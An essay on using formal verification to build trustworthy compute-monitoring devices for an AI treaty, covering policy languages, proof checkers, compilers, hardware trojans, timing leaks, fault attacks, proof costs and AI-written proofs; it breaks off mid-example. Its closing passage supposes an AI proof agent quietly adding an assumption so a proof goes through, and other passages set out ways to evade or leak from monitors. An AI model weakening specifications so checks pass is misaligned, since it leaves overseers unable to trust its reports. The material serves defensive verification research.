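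Cedar appeals to rival states mainly because software can compare two sets of its rules. According to *Cedar* (2024), the paper that introduced the language, its designers kept it simple enough to translate completely into logical formulas. An automatic solver can search these for a request that the old rules allow and the new ones forbid. If it finds one, the inspected party has an example of what it would lose. This search could enforce the "ratchet" that Aarne and Petrie discuss, which lets rules only become more permissive. They doubt that anyone could precisely state a broader promise, such as one that future rules will not disadvantage particular states.

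A more general language would allow rules with arithmetic and loops over the measurements. The best-known candidate is eBPF, a simple instruction set for loading small programs into the Linux kernel. Before running such a program, the kernel checks that it will finish and will not touch forbidden memory. But according to *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024), nobody has comprehensively proved this checker sound, and its code changes a great deal with every release. For speed, Linux also translates eBPF programs into the processor's own instructions. *Applying formal methods to BPF just-in-time compilers in the Linux kernel* (Nelson, 2020) reports 16 previously unknown bugs in five such translators.

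A treaty device can interpret its monitoring rules instead of translating them into machine code, since they need not run fast. *Femto-Containers* (2022) describes a small eBPF interpreter for low-power processors. Its developers used the proof assistant Coq to show that programs cannot reach memory outside their own area. This protects the signing key from a malicious rule but does not show that the rule gives the right verdict, so the parties would still have to read every rule.

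### Rules that arrive with a proof

Linux's checker rejects some safe programs because it tracks each number separately, as a range. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes *n* bytes into an 800-byte space, then writes at most 800 − *n* more. The two writes always fit, but the checker records only that the size of each is between 0 and 800 bytes. It therefore calculates that together they could reach 1,600 bytes, and rejects the program.

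*Proof-carrying code*, which George Necula and Peter Lee introduced in 1996, avoids this problem by having a program's author supply a proof that the program is safe. Finding the proof may take a powerful solver, but checking it is mechanical. The method also avoids the limits set by Rice's theorem, because the device never has to work out a program's behavior itself. A Linux extension called BCF uses this method when the ordinary checker can't establish that a program is safe.

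The proof checker then becomes critical. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in BCF's checker, which is about 5,000 lines of unverified C. One of its algebra rules did not account for products wrapping around. In 8-bit arithmetic 64 × 2 becomes −128, so the rule could produce a false statement, from which anything can be proved. They forged a 13-step proof that the checker accepted for any safety condition.

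Their replacement, Keel, has about 6,600 lines of C. They proved that it accepts only valid proofs, makes no memory errors, and uses time and memory that grow at most linearly with input size. Without that last limit, a hostile proof could keep a treaty device's guarantee processor busy and delay its statements. Keel stores its algebra rules in a table separate from the checking code, so the team added 13 rules without changing any C functions. Each rule typically took 35 lines of Lean. Keel still relies on the C compiler and the part of Linux that formulates the safety condition.

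The treaty parties could fix a safety condition for the device once and require a proof that each new rule meets it. The condition might require a rule to finish within a set number of steps, read only the agreed measurements, and output only yes or no. This would come closest to Dalrymple's demand that no later update endanger the owner's secrets. However, a rule that always answers "compliant" also meets the condition, so the inspecting party would have to examine what each rule decides as well as its proof.

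### A new rule every ten minutes

Dalrymple wants ten-minute policy changes partly to respond to AI emergencies. Automated checking could keep up, since Keel checks most proofs in about 12 microseconds, but auditors could not read as many as 144 new rules a day. A full update is not feasible at that speed.

Frequent new rules would also leak secrets, even if each rule could output only yes or no. One rule could test whether the first bit of a secret is 1, and the next could test the second bit. At 144 outputs a day, a majority of the approving states could extract a 256-bit encryption key in under two days, if the rules could read the memory that holds it. A list of permitted measurements would help. So would letting the inspected party study each new rule before it takes effect, but that would take longer than the ten minutes between rules.

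The parties can change a signed parameter that fast, and they can also switch that fast between rules they have already approved. They might agree on four settings, for example normal operation, a lower compute limit, no new training runs, and a complete stop. An emergency message would then contain only the number of a setting. The parties could still require a week's public notice for new rules, because they would have published all four settings long before. If none of the settings fit an emergency, the parties would have to wait for a new rule or choose a setting that stops more than necessary.

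Even then, guaranteeing a faster response makes unwanted shutdowns more likely. A device with no outgoing connection cannot check for newer settings, so it has to stop when its current permission runs out. To guarantee a ten-minute response, each permission would have to last about ten minutes, and a broken antenna or a jammed signal would then halt the data center. The parties would probably want permissions to last days or weeks and accept a slower response from owners who block the signal. They also have to decide who may send the emergency message, because a state that can send it alone could shut down its rival's chips, while requiring every state to sign would let a state that is causing the emergency block the message.

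### Capturing evidence now and judging it later

The parties can keep most of the flexible software out of the device. Cankaya's hash-only taps and sealed audit room already separate capturing evidence from judging it, so a new rule changes only the software in that room. The code that captures the evidence and the proof of that code stay the same.

Judging workloads later also makes it harder for an owner to adjust a workload until a classifier passes it. The owner can test against current classifiers but not against future ones, which auditors can run on old evidence. The treaty would have to state that the detection method may improve after the fact but the rules may not change. Otherwise, a state could be found guilty of breaking a rule that did not exist when it acted.

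The operation record also becomes more practical. A 90-day run on 100,000 chips would produce about 7.8 petabytes, which fits on roughly 400 20-terabyte hard drives. The guarantee processors would only have to hash their own parts of the record, and the analysis could wait for an audit. Petrie and Aarne use an airplane's black box as an analogy for records that stay with the owner until an incident.

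The cost of storing network traffic is harder to estimate. A US government policy that ended in May 2026 called for federal civilian agencies at its highest logging level to keep complete network traffic for 72 hours, while a treaty would probably require keeping it for months. An owner whose software produces exactly the same network packets every time could regenerate the traffic instead of storing it, but ordinary operating systems divide data into packets differently from one run to the next.

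Later evaluation also brings the problems of the audit room, including exact reruns, false alarms and leaks through the inspecting party's machines. Restricting the output can limit the leaks. Agentic Witnessing, a protocol that Cankaya cites, has a language model read private files and answer each question with only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", which is at most two bits.

*Zero-knowledge proofs* might eventually let the inspecting party remove its machines from the room. These cryptographic proofs show that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its secret inputs. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one graphics processor to prove a single pass through a language model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 100 processors could prove about 11,000 randomly chosen requests a day. If none failed, the inspecting party could be 95% confident that less than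 0.028% of that day's requests were false. Such proofs use whole numbers and do not yet exactly reproduce the rounding of AI chips. They would also show only that a claimed computation took place, so someone would still have to judge whether the treaty permits it.

Software added later can find only what is in the collected evidence. Taps on the links between a cluster and the outside world capture questions and answers, but not the much heavier traffic inside a training run. The parties therefore have to decide at the start what to capture, because correcting a wrong choice would require new hardware.

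Most importantly, judging the evidence later cannot stop a violation in progress. As a partial remedy, Petrie and Aarne suggest that chips receive their next licence only after auditors have accepted the evidence for the previous period. This needs very little trusted code because the licence check would still only compare dates. With one-month licences, a cheater could run for about a month, plus the time the audit takes. But whoever issues the licences could also withhold them from a state that had passed every audit, so the treaty would need to fix the conditions for refusing one.

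## Checking what the proofs assume about compilers and chips

The proofs described so far are about source code or models of it. A treaty device runs machine code on a physical chip, and a fault or deliberate change anywhere from the compiler to the chip could make a program sign a false statement even if its proof is correct.

In *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, a paper from the US nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, Brotz (2019) suggests that the parties follow a device through its development and compare the product of each stage with that of the stage before. An *exact comparison* checks a copy bit by bit against a version that the parties already trust, and leaves very little doubt. A *functional comparison* checks whether two different things, such as a C program and its machine code, do the same job and nothing extra. Brotz expects functional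 comparisons to leave some doubt, and says that many of the tools for them are still research projects or do not exist.

The table lists what stands between a proved source file and a working device.

| What the proof takes for granted | Remedy | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The compiler translates the source code correctly. | A verified compiler, or a proof that the machine code matches the source | Handwritten assembly, and code that nobody has put through either method |
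| The proof checker accepts only valid proofs. | Another checker, written independently | A mistake that both checkers share |
| The processor follows its instruction manual. | A proof that the circuit design matches a model of the instructions | Everything on the chip outside the model |
| Only the processor writes to memory. | Links that give other devices no access to memory | Whether the wiring matches the plan |
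| Timing and shared hardware reveal no secrets. | Code with secret-independent timing, time protection, separate chips | Undocumented parts of the processor that remember earlier work |
| Nobody disturbs the chip. | Repeated checks, duplicate cores, a tamper-responsive enclosure | Disturbances that affect both copies or escape the sensors |
| The factory made the chip that the engineers designed. | Inspection, and matching devices from rival suppliers | No known method finds every hidden change |

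### From source code to machine code

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that tests compilers by writing random C programs. Csmith avoids the 191 kinds of operation whose results the C standard leaves undefined, so each program has only one correct result. The team compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and looked for a compiler that disagreed with the majority. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong machine code for some valid program. One version of GCC, a widely used compiler, produced code that treated 1 as larger than 255. A treaty device that checks a total against a limit makes the same kind of comparison.

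A *verified compiler* has a proof that its output does only what the source code allows. The best known is CompCert, a compiler for C. Yang and colleagues used Csmith to test it and found five defects, all in the unproved front end, which reads the program's text. The seL4 Foundation quotes their later result that, after about six years of processor time, they could not find any case where the early 2011 version produced wrong code. The other compilers they tested all had bugs in the middle stages of compilation, which CompCert's proof covers.

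CompCert was still not enough for seL4. Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2013), in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, explain that CompCert's proof and seL4's proof each rely on their own mathematical description of C. Kernel code sometimes breaks the C standard on purpose, and in those places the two descriptions might disagree. They therefore left the compiler unproved and checked its output:

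1. A tool translates the C code into a mathematical model. The proof that seL4 meets its specification already uses this model.
2. A *decompiler* reads the machine code and works out what each function does, proving its conclusions from a detailed model of the Arm processor.
3. Other tools convert both results into graphs, in which each point tests a condition, changes a value or calls a function.
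4. Automatic solvers search for an input on which the two graphs would behave differently. If they can show that there is none, the machine code matches the source.

Suppose the source code multiplies a 32-bit number by 8 and the compiler instead shifts its bits three places to the left. The solver can confirm that the results agree for all 2³² possible inputs.

Sewell and colleagues checked 9,500 lines of C this way, which GCC had compiled into 11,736 instructions. They ran GCC at a moderate optimization level, which makes kernel calls 15 to 20% slower than at seL4's usual setting. A device that signs one statement an hour can tolerate that slowdown. According to Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*, the result now holds for 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V processors, including the type that already seemed best for a guarantee processor.

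This method also helps rival states detect a sabotaged compiler. An engineer could alter a compiler to mistranslate only the signature check. Testing with random programs like Csmith's would almost certainly miss the change, but checking the compiled signature code itself would reveal it, whoever supplied the compiler.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of unproven Arm assembly. The auditors also need to know that the chip runs the file that the tool checked. They can hash that file and confirm that the result exactly matches the fingerprint that the boot code records. The other trusted components would need the same treatment as the kernel. SymCrypt's proofs, for example, cover Rust code, so a device that used SymCrypt would still depend on the Rust compiler. Until somebody extends the method to such code, the parties could compile it with two unrelated compilers and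 compare the results, as Csmith's developers did.

### Proof checkers small enough to rewrite

Trustworthy Systems puts seL4's proofs at nearly a million lines. Nobody reads a formal proof that large from start to finish, so auditors have to trust the program that checks it.

Isabelle, which checks most of seL4's proofs, keeps this program small through a design that several proof tools share. Only a small core can create theorems, and only by applying the basic rules of logic. Thousands of other procedures help people find proofs, but they must submit each step to the core. A bug in one of them can make a proof fail but cannot create a false theorem. The core of HOL Light, which checks some of Amazon's cryptographic code, has about 400 lines, and Lean's has several thousand.

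Each state could write its own checker of that size, export the proof as a long list of elementary steps, and run the checker on the list. Lean already has independently written checkers, including one in Rust and one in Lean itself, and Isabelle supports a small external checker. A false proof would then have to pass two programs written by different people in different languages.

Independent checkers can still share a mistake if their developers worked from the same wrong description of the logic. In the mid-2010s, researchers showed that Isabelle accepted certain circular definitions that allowed proofs of false statements, and its developers then tightened the rules.

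Z3, one of the two solvers that compare seL4's machine code with its source, has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and no small core, so Sewell and colleagues' result rests on weaker evidence than the proofs about the C code. *Formal Replay of Translation Validation for Highly Optimised C* (2014) describes an attempt to repeat the result with the most dependable tools available. Treaty parties could require solvers to output a proof that a small checker can verify, the approach Keel takes for Linux.

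The seL4 developers advise people to worry more about the assumptions than about the checker. That seems right for tools with a small core, but the 13 bugs in BCF's checker show that it doesn't hold for every program called a proof checker.

### Processors and their models

A proof about machine code needs a precise description of what each instruction does. Sewell and colleagues used a description that grew out of a project started in 2000, in which the computer scientist Anthony Fox proved that the design of an early processor, the ARM6, followed its instruction set. Fox's later description covers versions 4 to 7 of the Arm instruction set, but no proof connects it to modern chips. Fox and Myreen instead tested it by running instructions on several chips and comparing the results with its predictions.

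Such testing can miss rare errors. In 1994, Intel's Pentium processor turned out to divide some numbers wrongly because of missing entries in an internal table. The error affected about one in nine billion random pairs of numbers. Even a program proved correct would have given wrong answers on that chip when it divided an affected pair.

Engineers can now prove much more about small processors with published designs. One example is CHERIoT-Ibex, a variant of OpenTitan's 32-bit RISC-V core, Ibex, with extra memory protection. Researchers at the University of Oxford and their partners translated an official-style model of its instructions into a form that hardware proof tools can read, then proved that the processor reads and writes memory exactly as the model would. The proof covers the circuit design for every program, which testing could not do. It does not cover the rest of the chip, such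 as the memory and the cryptographic circuits, or show that the factory built the design correctly.

The parties cannot simply run seL4 on Ibex. The verified versions of seL4 need *virtual memory*, hardware that gives each program its own private view of memory, and Ibex doesn't have it. The proofs also provide less assurance about virtual memory than about other parts of the kernel. The developers worked out by hand which conditions the kernel must meet to use virtual memory safely, and the proof tool cannot detect whether they missed one.

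Some of seL4's assumptions have failed in practice, as the cache flaw in the 32-bit Arm versions showed. The seL4 Foundation reports small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including hardware assumptions, compiler assumptions and boot code. The list of assumptions is therefore a good guide to where auditors should spend their time.

A sensible compromise would be to use two processors. A 64-bit core could run seL4 and most of the components, while a separate Ibex core holds the signing key and runs a short program with no operating system. Each job would then run on the processor that has the stronger proofs for it.

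### Leaks through timing and shared hardware

Programs that take turns on a processor also share parts of it, such as the *cache*, which stores recently used data where the processor can reach it quickly. If one program fills the cache, the next runs slightly slower and can learn something about the first by timing its own work. seL4's confidentiality theorem does not cover timing leaks because its model of the hardware has no clock.

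If a malicious signer in the five-component example device could pass one bit to the network driver each time the processor switched between them, 100 times a second, it could send a 256-bit secret, enough to recreate the signing key, in under three seconds. Whoever controlled the driver could then forge statements of compliance.

Cryptographic code with secret-independent timing prevents an honest signer from leaking by accident, but a malicious signer can still send signals on purpose. *Time protection*, a set of kernel mechanisms from the seL4 researchers, aims to stop both kinds of leak. When one domain's turn ends, the kernel clears the processor core's caches and other traces of earlier work. It then waits until a fixed time to start the next domain, so that the next domain can't learn anything from how long the clearing took. Each domain also gets its own share of any larger cache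 and its own copy of the kernel.

The fixed wait must exceed the running time of the kernel's slowest operation. Trustworthy Systems has proved upper limits on the running time of seL4's operations on one older Arm processor, and would have to prove similar limits for any other. The group has tested time protection but has not yet proved it correct. The proof will also depend on the hardware, because the kernel can only clear what the processor allows, and many commercial processors have no instruction that clears everything. The seL4 researchers and their partners added one to an open 64-bit RISC-V core, which is another reason to prefer open designs.

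Certification does not replace this work. Baker and colleagues point out that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's Trusted Platform Module, a component that protects keys, through a weakness in the timing of its signatures. The module had a high security certification.

Until time protection has a proof, it is safer to put components that must not leak to each other on separate chips. The inspected party should already insist on a fixed format and schedule for statements, and these would also make it harder for a leaked secret to get out of the building.

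### Deliberate disturbance

Proofs assume that the chip is working within its normal conditions. Someone with physical access can make correct code misbehave by disturbing the chip so that it stores a wrong value or skips an instruction. A cosmic ray can have the same effect. The risk of deliberate interference is unusually high for a treaty device, because the inspected party owns the building and can practice on identical devices. Cankaya lists protection against such disturbances among the open questions.

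One defence is to repeat important checks:

```c
if (check(update) != YES) halt();
if (check(update) != YES) halt();
install(update);
```

If a disturbance defeats each check once in 1,000 attempts, and the two checks fail independently, it defeats both once in a million attempts. At one attempt a second, the expected time to success rises from about 17 minutes to more than 11 days. The device therefore also has to respond to failed attempts, for example by wiping its keys after the first few.

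An optimizing compiler may remove a repeated check, because in the mathematical model the repetition can never change the outcome. A proof that the machine code matches the source would still succeed, because the behavior without disturbances is the same. OpenTitan's firmware hides some values from the compiler so that it cannot detect that a check is redundant. The firmware also represents "true" and "false" by two numbers that differ in eight bits, so flipping a single bit of one never gives the other. Auditors have to confirm in the machine code that these defences have survived compilation.

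OpenTitan repeats the computation in hardware, using two copies of the Ibex core that run the same program, one a few clock cycles behind the other. A circuit compares their outputs and raises an alarm if they differ. Because of the delay, a single disturbance hits the two copies at different points in the program. But the copies have the same design, so they also share any design error or hidden change.

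The third defence is flexHEG's tamper-protected enclosure. As Dalrymple describes it, sensors detect heat, mechanical force and electrical interference, while generators produce ultrasonic and electromagnetic noise to mask any signals that escape. The keys that decrypt the memory come from tiny random variations in the enclosed hardware, and the fuses that destroy them are buried between its layers. Cankaya doubts that any enclosure will soon offer full assurance against an adversary whose abilities are unknown, and would add guards and cameras. That caution seems right for a device in a rival's data center.

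### Hidden changes in the silicon

A *hardware Trojan* is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. According to NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), the risk is greatest in the early stages of design and manufacture.

Formal methods can find hardware Trojans in a chip's design before it is manufactured. A team at North Dakota State University developed checks for a class of chips that work without a central clock, and NDSU (2026) reports that the checks found every Trojan planted in 28 designs. The Trojans stayed dormant until they received a specially made abnormal input, so ordinary tests would have missed them. However, the checks examine only the design, so they can't show that the factory built the chip as designed.

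Finished chips are harder to check. Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026) write in *COVERT* that most detection methods do not work on chips bought on the open market, because the buyer cannot see the design and has no trusted sample for comparison. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a survey by Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), covers the whole process from design to fabrication and concludes that no single technique provides sufficient protection. Cankaya and colleagues cite this finding when discussing highly capable adversaries, and they name three of the dangers, none of which an update can repair. A supplier can hide a malicious function in a circuit block that it licenses to the chip's designers. A factory can change the chemical treatment of the silicon while leaving the visible layout intact. Someone can also replace the chip inside its package.

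HiPEAC's *cybersecurity integrity of hardware supply chains* notes that nobody has conclusively documented a hardware Trojan in practice. This is less reassuring for a treaty than for ordinary buyers, since a state would have a strong motive to plant one and a successful Trojan would go undetected. Ilhan and colleagues recommend several layers of protection, with the strictest for the most critical chips, and neutral third parties to check manufacturers without exposing their secrets. Guarantee processors would need the strictest protection, but inspectors would have far fewer designs to examine than if they had to check every AI chip.

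Nuclear arms control has faced the same problem for longer. Inspectors want to confirm that an object is a real warhead by measuring its radiation, but the measurements would reveal its design. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to build an *information barrier*, a device that takes the measurement and displays only pass or fail. The owner worries that the device leaks information, and the inspector worries that it has a hidden switch that turns a fail into a pass. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) found that almost thirty years of work had produced no viable and widely accepted system, because it is hard to show that electronics contain no hidden switches or leaks. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) still called the inspector's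 side of the problem open.

Kütt and Glaser built an information barrier around a very old computer, an Apple IIe from the early 1980s. Enthusiasts have mapped all 4,237 transistors in its 6502 processor, whereas a modern processor has billions. The 6502 was designed in the 1970s, when nobody could have planned a backdoor for a warhead inspection that did not yet exist. The program takes up about 4,000 bytes. In 150 measurements of each, the device clearly distinguished a reference source from one with a small added amount of another radioactive material. A processor this slow could not hash a data center's traffic, but it could compare an hourly total with a limit.

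Vavrek and colleagues test the whole device instead of inspecting its parts. Before handing it over, the inspector runs a secret series of random inputs, including unusual settings and false dates, and records the outputs. When the device comes back, the inspector repeats the series and looks for differences larger than chance would explain. In their demonstration with a radiation detector, the method caught two kinds of tampering, one of which inflated the readings only during the hour of a scheduled inspection. If each test sets the clock to a random time in the week, 500 tests have about a 95% chance of hitting that hour. They would have practically no chance of setting off a trigger that requires one secret 64-bit number. The method also needs a clean device at the first test, so it can reveal later tampering but not a change made at the factory.

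Another approach avoids electronics at the sensitive point. Yan and Glaser's *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* describes a Princeton proposal in which the owner preloads non-electronic detectors with the negative of the expected image. A genuine warhead cancels out the negative, so the inspector sees a blank result that reveals nothing about the design. Cankaya's optical splitters follow the same principle, since they contain no logic and both sides can understand them. Where the device needs logic, the best protection available is to compare results from rival suppliers' chips, because a Trojan would have to be in all of them to go undetected.

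### Whether the defender wins

Dalrymple argues that in software "the defender just wins" once attackers and defenders are both as capable as they can be. The evidence comes from HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), whose teams rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. They wrote flight code in languages that rule out memory errors, ran seL4 on Little Bird's mission computer, and confined untrusted software to its own partition. In 2015, DARPA had professional hackers attack the helicopter for six weeks. The hackers were given access to one part of its computer system but could not break out of it or take over the flight controls.

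Six weeks of failed attacks do not prove that a system has no exploitable bugs, and the proofs covered only some of the code. It is still plausible that software can be free of such bugs, because a program is a finite mathematical object and a proof can cover every input at once. If no input triggers an exploit, more skill or computing power won't help an attacker find one. Every copy of a program is also identical, and anyone can use a hash to confirm that a device holds the proved version.

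Chips lack these advantages. Auditors cannot hash a piece of silicon, so they need functional comparisons, which leave doubt. Chips also respond to heat, radiation and voltage, and a proof covers only the influences included in its model. The HACMS hackers attacked through software, but a treaty device has to withstand a state that owns the building where it is installed and may control a chip factory.

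Dalrymple calls securing hardware against electromagnetic and physical attack "less clearly possible", but is optimistic. The argument is that every signal or tool must cross the surface around a device, and signals weaken with distance, so engineers should be able to list all the ways in and out and block each one. But the list can have omissions, just as a specification can, and no proof tool can search the physical world for them. Even a perfect enclosure would not protect against a Trojan that was in the chip before it was sealed.

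## Estimating the cost of proofs and of later changes

Until recently, engineers rarely proved software correct because a proof took too many specialists too long. seL4 is the best-documented example. Its first proof, finished in 2009, took about 200,000 lines to cover 7,500 lines of C.

### Why the totals for seL4 differ

Published figures for the effort range from 12 to 25 person-years, mainly because they cover different work. Trustworthy Systems gives about 25 for the whole project, from design and documentation to coding and proof. Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* gives about 25 for the verification alone, including models the team explored and then dropped. About 12 of those went on the kernel proof, and most of the rest went on tools, libraries and a precise model of C. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites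 about 20 for the proof.

Costs per line vary for the same reason. Klein, who led the proof, calculates about $700 a line for all 25 person-years and less than $350 for the 12. *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (Potts, Bourquin and colleagues, 2014) gives $362 for the correctness proof and another $78 for the security proofs. Both compare their figures with a rule of thumb of $1,000 a line for certification at the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international security standard. Klein concedes that the comparison is not entirely fair, because that certification mostly concerns security properties and involves more than verification.

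### A budget at seL4's pace

Suppose a treaty device needs new proofs for 15,000 lines of trusted code. The seL4 team proved 7,500 lines in 12 person-years, or 625 lines per person-year, so 15,000 lines would take 24 person-years. If the project also had to develop its own tools and do its own research, as seL4 did, the rate would fall to 300 lines per person-year and the total would be 50 person-years. Klein estimated that the same team could repeat the work in eight to ten person-years. At that rate, the device would take 16 to 20 person-years.

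The flexHEG roadmap estimates that the guarantee processor's circuit block will take 10 to 40 person-years, and Petrie and Aarne expect the language for describing operations and its checking system together to take about 20. Proofs written at seL4's pace would therefore add a task of similar size.

At $440 a line, the proofs would cost a modest $6.6 million, about the price of 220 AI accelerators at $30,000 each. Time is a bigger problem, since six specialists would need four years, as long as the upper estimate Ansari cites for developing on-chip metering.

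Multiplying lines of code by a fixed rate can also produce a budget that is far off, because proof effort grows faster than code. Much of a kernel proof consists of showing that every function preserves every *invariant*, a condition that must always hold, such as "no program can write to the kernel's memory". With 100 functions and 80 invariants, there are 8,000 combinations to consider, and doubling both numbers gives 32,000. Many combinations are trivial, but this growth is consistent with Heiser's rule that effort grows with the square of the specification's length.

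If specifications grow in proportion to code, the rule gives very different answers for the same 15,000 lines:

- One program of 15,000 lines would take four times seL4's 12 person-years, or 48.
- Ten independent components of 1,500 lines would take about half a person-year each, or 4.8 in total, plus the work of proving that they fit together.

So how designers divide the code could matter more than its length. Klein expects application code to be easier to divide than a microkernel, whose parts depend heavily on one another.

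### Changing code that already has a proof

Potts and colleagues point out that rerunning a proof after a change shows immediately whether the change broke anything. If it did, someone has to repair the proof, and the cost of the repair depends more on how many invariants the change affects than on how many lines it touches.

The seL4 team's 2009 paper reports that adding a kernel call that combined a short sequence of existing calls took a day to design and write, and less than a person-week to prove. Adding a new kind of capability, for replying to messages, changed less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year, because it broke assumptions about capabilities that proofs throughout the kernel relied on.

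For a treaty device, the second kind of change is dangerous as well as laborious. If the parties discovered a flaw whose repair required changes throughout the proofs, they could install an unproved patch or keep running code with a known hole while specialists worked for months. Neither state could be sure that the other was not already exploiting the flaw. At the rates above, a device with 20 small changes and two large ones over ten years would need about 2.4 person-years of repairs. That is a manageable amount of work, but the two large repairs might come when the parties could least tolerate a delay.

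### AI systems that write proofs

Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, written when Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code was new, found that the agent could complete many complex proof steps but still needed a human "project manager". In February 2026, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues reported that a small model trained on seL4's proofs proved 341 of 660 seL4 theorems (52%), each in one attempt and without feedback from Isabelle. The best earlier result was 27%, on a different set of 340 theorems.

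These tests made the job easier than a real project would. People had already stated each theorem, and the researchers gave the model the definitions and smaller results it needed. Even so, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) shows an seL4 theorem that general-purpose language models could not prove after several rounds of error messages. An engineer on Microsoft's SymCrypt had said by June 2026 that the team was verifying code faster than it could write it, according to slides from the developers of Lean (2026). In another project in the slides, Claude handled proof repair and routine cases, but people still had to devise new proof strategies.

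In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a much bigger effort with the company Theorem. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it large numbers of generated inputs. Each test starts from an *entry point*, a small program that passes the input to the library. Claude turned such tests into theorems about every input up to a limit.

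EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs for 239 entry points that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The proofs are limited to inputs under 64 megabytes and a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs total 180 million lines. If printed, they would make a stack 450 meters high by Trustworthy Systems' measure.

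The project could grow this large partly because people had already done much of the specification work. The testers had chosen the entry points, and "does not crash" means the same thing for every library. A treaty device, by contrast, needs properties written specifically for it. The counter that wrapped around at 2³² would have passed a no-crash proof, because it gave the wrong answer without crashing.

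*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a November project at Google DeepMind that proved more demanding properties of the unmodified machine code in the library behind the messaging app Signal. One is that an attacker who steals today's keys cannot read past messages. People guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and other agents then searched for proofs on their own. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's core checked it against the approved specification. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust.

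### A kernel proved in 102 days

The closest comparison with seL4 is a proof of xv6, a small Unix-like kernel that MIT uses for teaching. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, by Frans Kaashoek and Nickolai Zeldovich, reports that the proof took 102 days, including the time to develop the proof framework. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly and runs on several processor cores.

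The researchers proved properties of the compiled program, starting with its first instruction after power-on. The proof therefore does not assume that the compiler is correct, and it covers the boot code, which seL4's proof still leaves out. It also exposed ten bugs in the kernel and one in the official RISC-V model. The bug in the model let one processor core restore a memory mapping that another had deleted.

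But the theorem does not show that one program's secrets cannot leak to another or that the system will ever respond, and a treaty device needs both guarantees. A kernel that hung forever would satisfy the theorem, so the researchers also ran xv6 to confirm that it produces output.

The xv6 proof is far longer relative to its code than the seL4 proof is. For comparison, Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives a proof-to-code ratio of 8 for the CompCert compiler.

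| Project | Code | Proof | Lines of proof per line of code | Who wrote the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, 2009 | 7,500 lines of C | 200,000 lines | 27 | People |
| Atmosphere, 2025 | About 6,000 lines of Rust | 20,100 lines, including specifications | 3.4 | People, with an automatic solver |
| xv6, 2026 | 6,657 lines of C and assembly | 1.6 million lines | 240 | AI agents |

When people wrote proofs by hand, a high proof-to-code ratio usually meant that the proof took a lot of work. The xv6 agents often wrote out a long, specialized argument where a human would have called a general search procedure, because the long version checks faster. The ratio is now a poor measure of human effort, though both states still have to run every line through their checkers.

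Changes also came to take less work. Recompiling a kernel can move code and data, which breaks proofs about the compiled program even if the source change was tiny. After each change to xv6's source, an agent repaired all the proofs within several hours. Changes that cut across the proofs were harder. One agent spent two days revising a plan to adapt the disk cache's proofs to a weaker memory model, without getting closer to a solution. The researchers then brought in two other agents to criticize the plan. After about ten rounds of criticism over a few hours, the first agent finished the proofs in two hours. By comparison, seL4's cross-cutting change had taken a person-year.

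### The budget with AI

The budget now uses the pace of the xv6 project. If both researchers worked on it full-time, they spent 0.56 person-years, a pace of one person-year per 12,000 lines. The table applies this pace to the 15,000-line device. The other entries are assumptions, chosen to be cautious.

| Work | Assumption | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Proving that the code gives correct results | The same pace as xv6 | 1.3 |
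| Proving that it keeps secrets and always responds | As much work again | 1.3 |
| Modeling the chip and its connections | One person for a year | 1 |
| Writing, testing and agreeing on the specification | Two people from each state for a year | 4 |
| Total | | 7.6 |

The total is about a third of the 24 person-years the work would take at seL4's pace. If the agents worked at a third of their xv6 speed, it would rise to 12.8 person-years. The budget leaves out computing costs and the audit by each state. It also assumes people as capable as Kaashoek and Zeldovich, who had already verified other systems and wrote prompts about three times as long as their paper.

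More than half of the 7.6 person-years now go to the specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) also report, in *The proof is in the spec*, that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications, models and the choice of abstractions. Their company sells verification services, but the xv6 project supports their claim. Its agents were good at filling in proofs but poor at finding useful abstractions. For the file system, they reasoned about individual disk blocks until the researchers made them use the concepts of files and directories.

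The states can share the cost of a proof because either can check a proof that the other paid for, but each needs its own people to work on the specification.

### What to leave to an AI

Rival states can accept a formal proof without trusting its author, even if the author is an AI. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if the model invents nonsense, because the proof checker rejects the invalid proof and the model has to try again.

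This argument does not extend to the statement that the proof establishes. Suppose an agent cannot prove that the measurement code counts every operation. It could make the problem disappear by adding an assumption:

```
wanted     device signs "W complied"
           implies  operations(W) < limit

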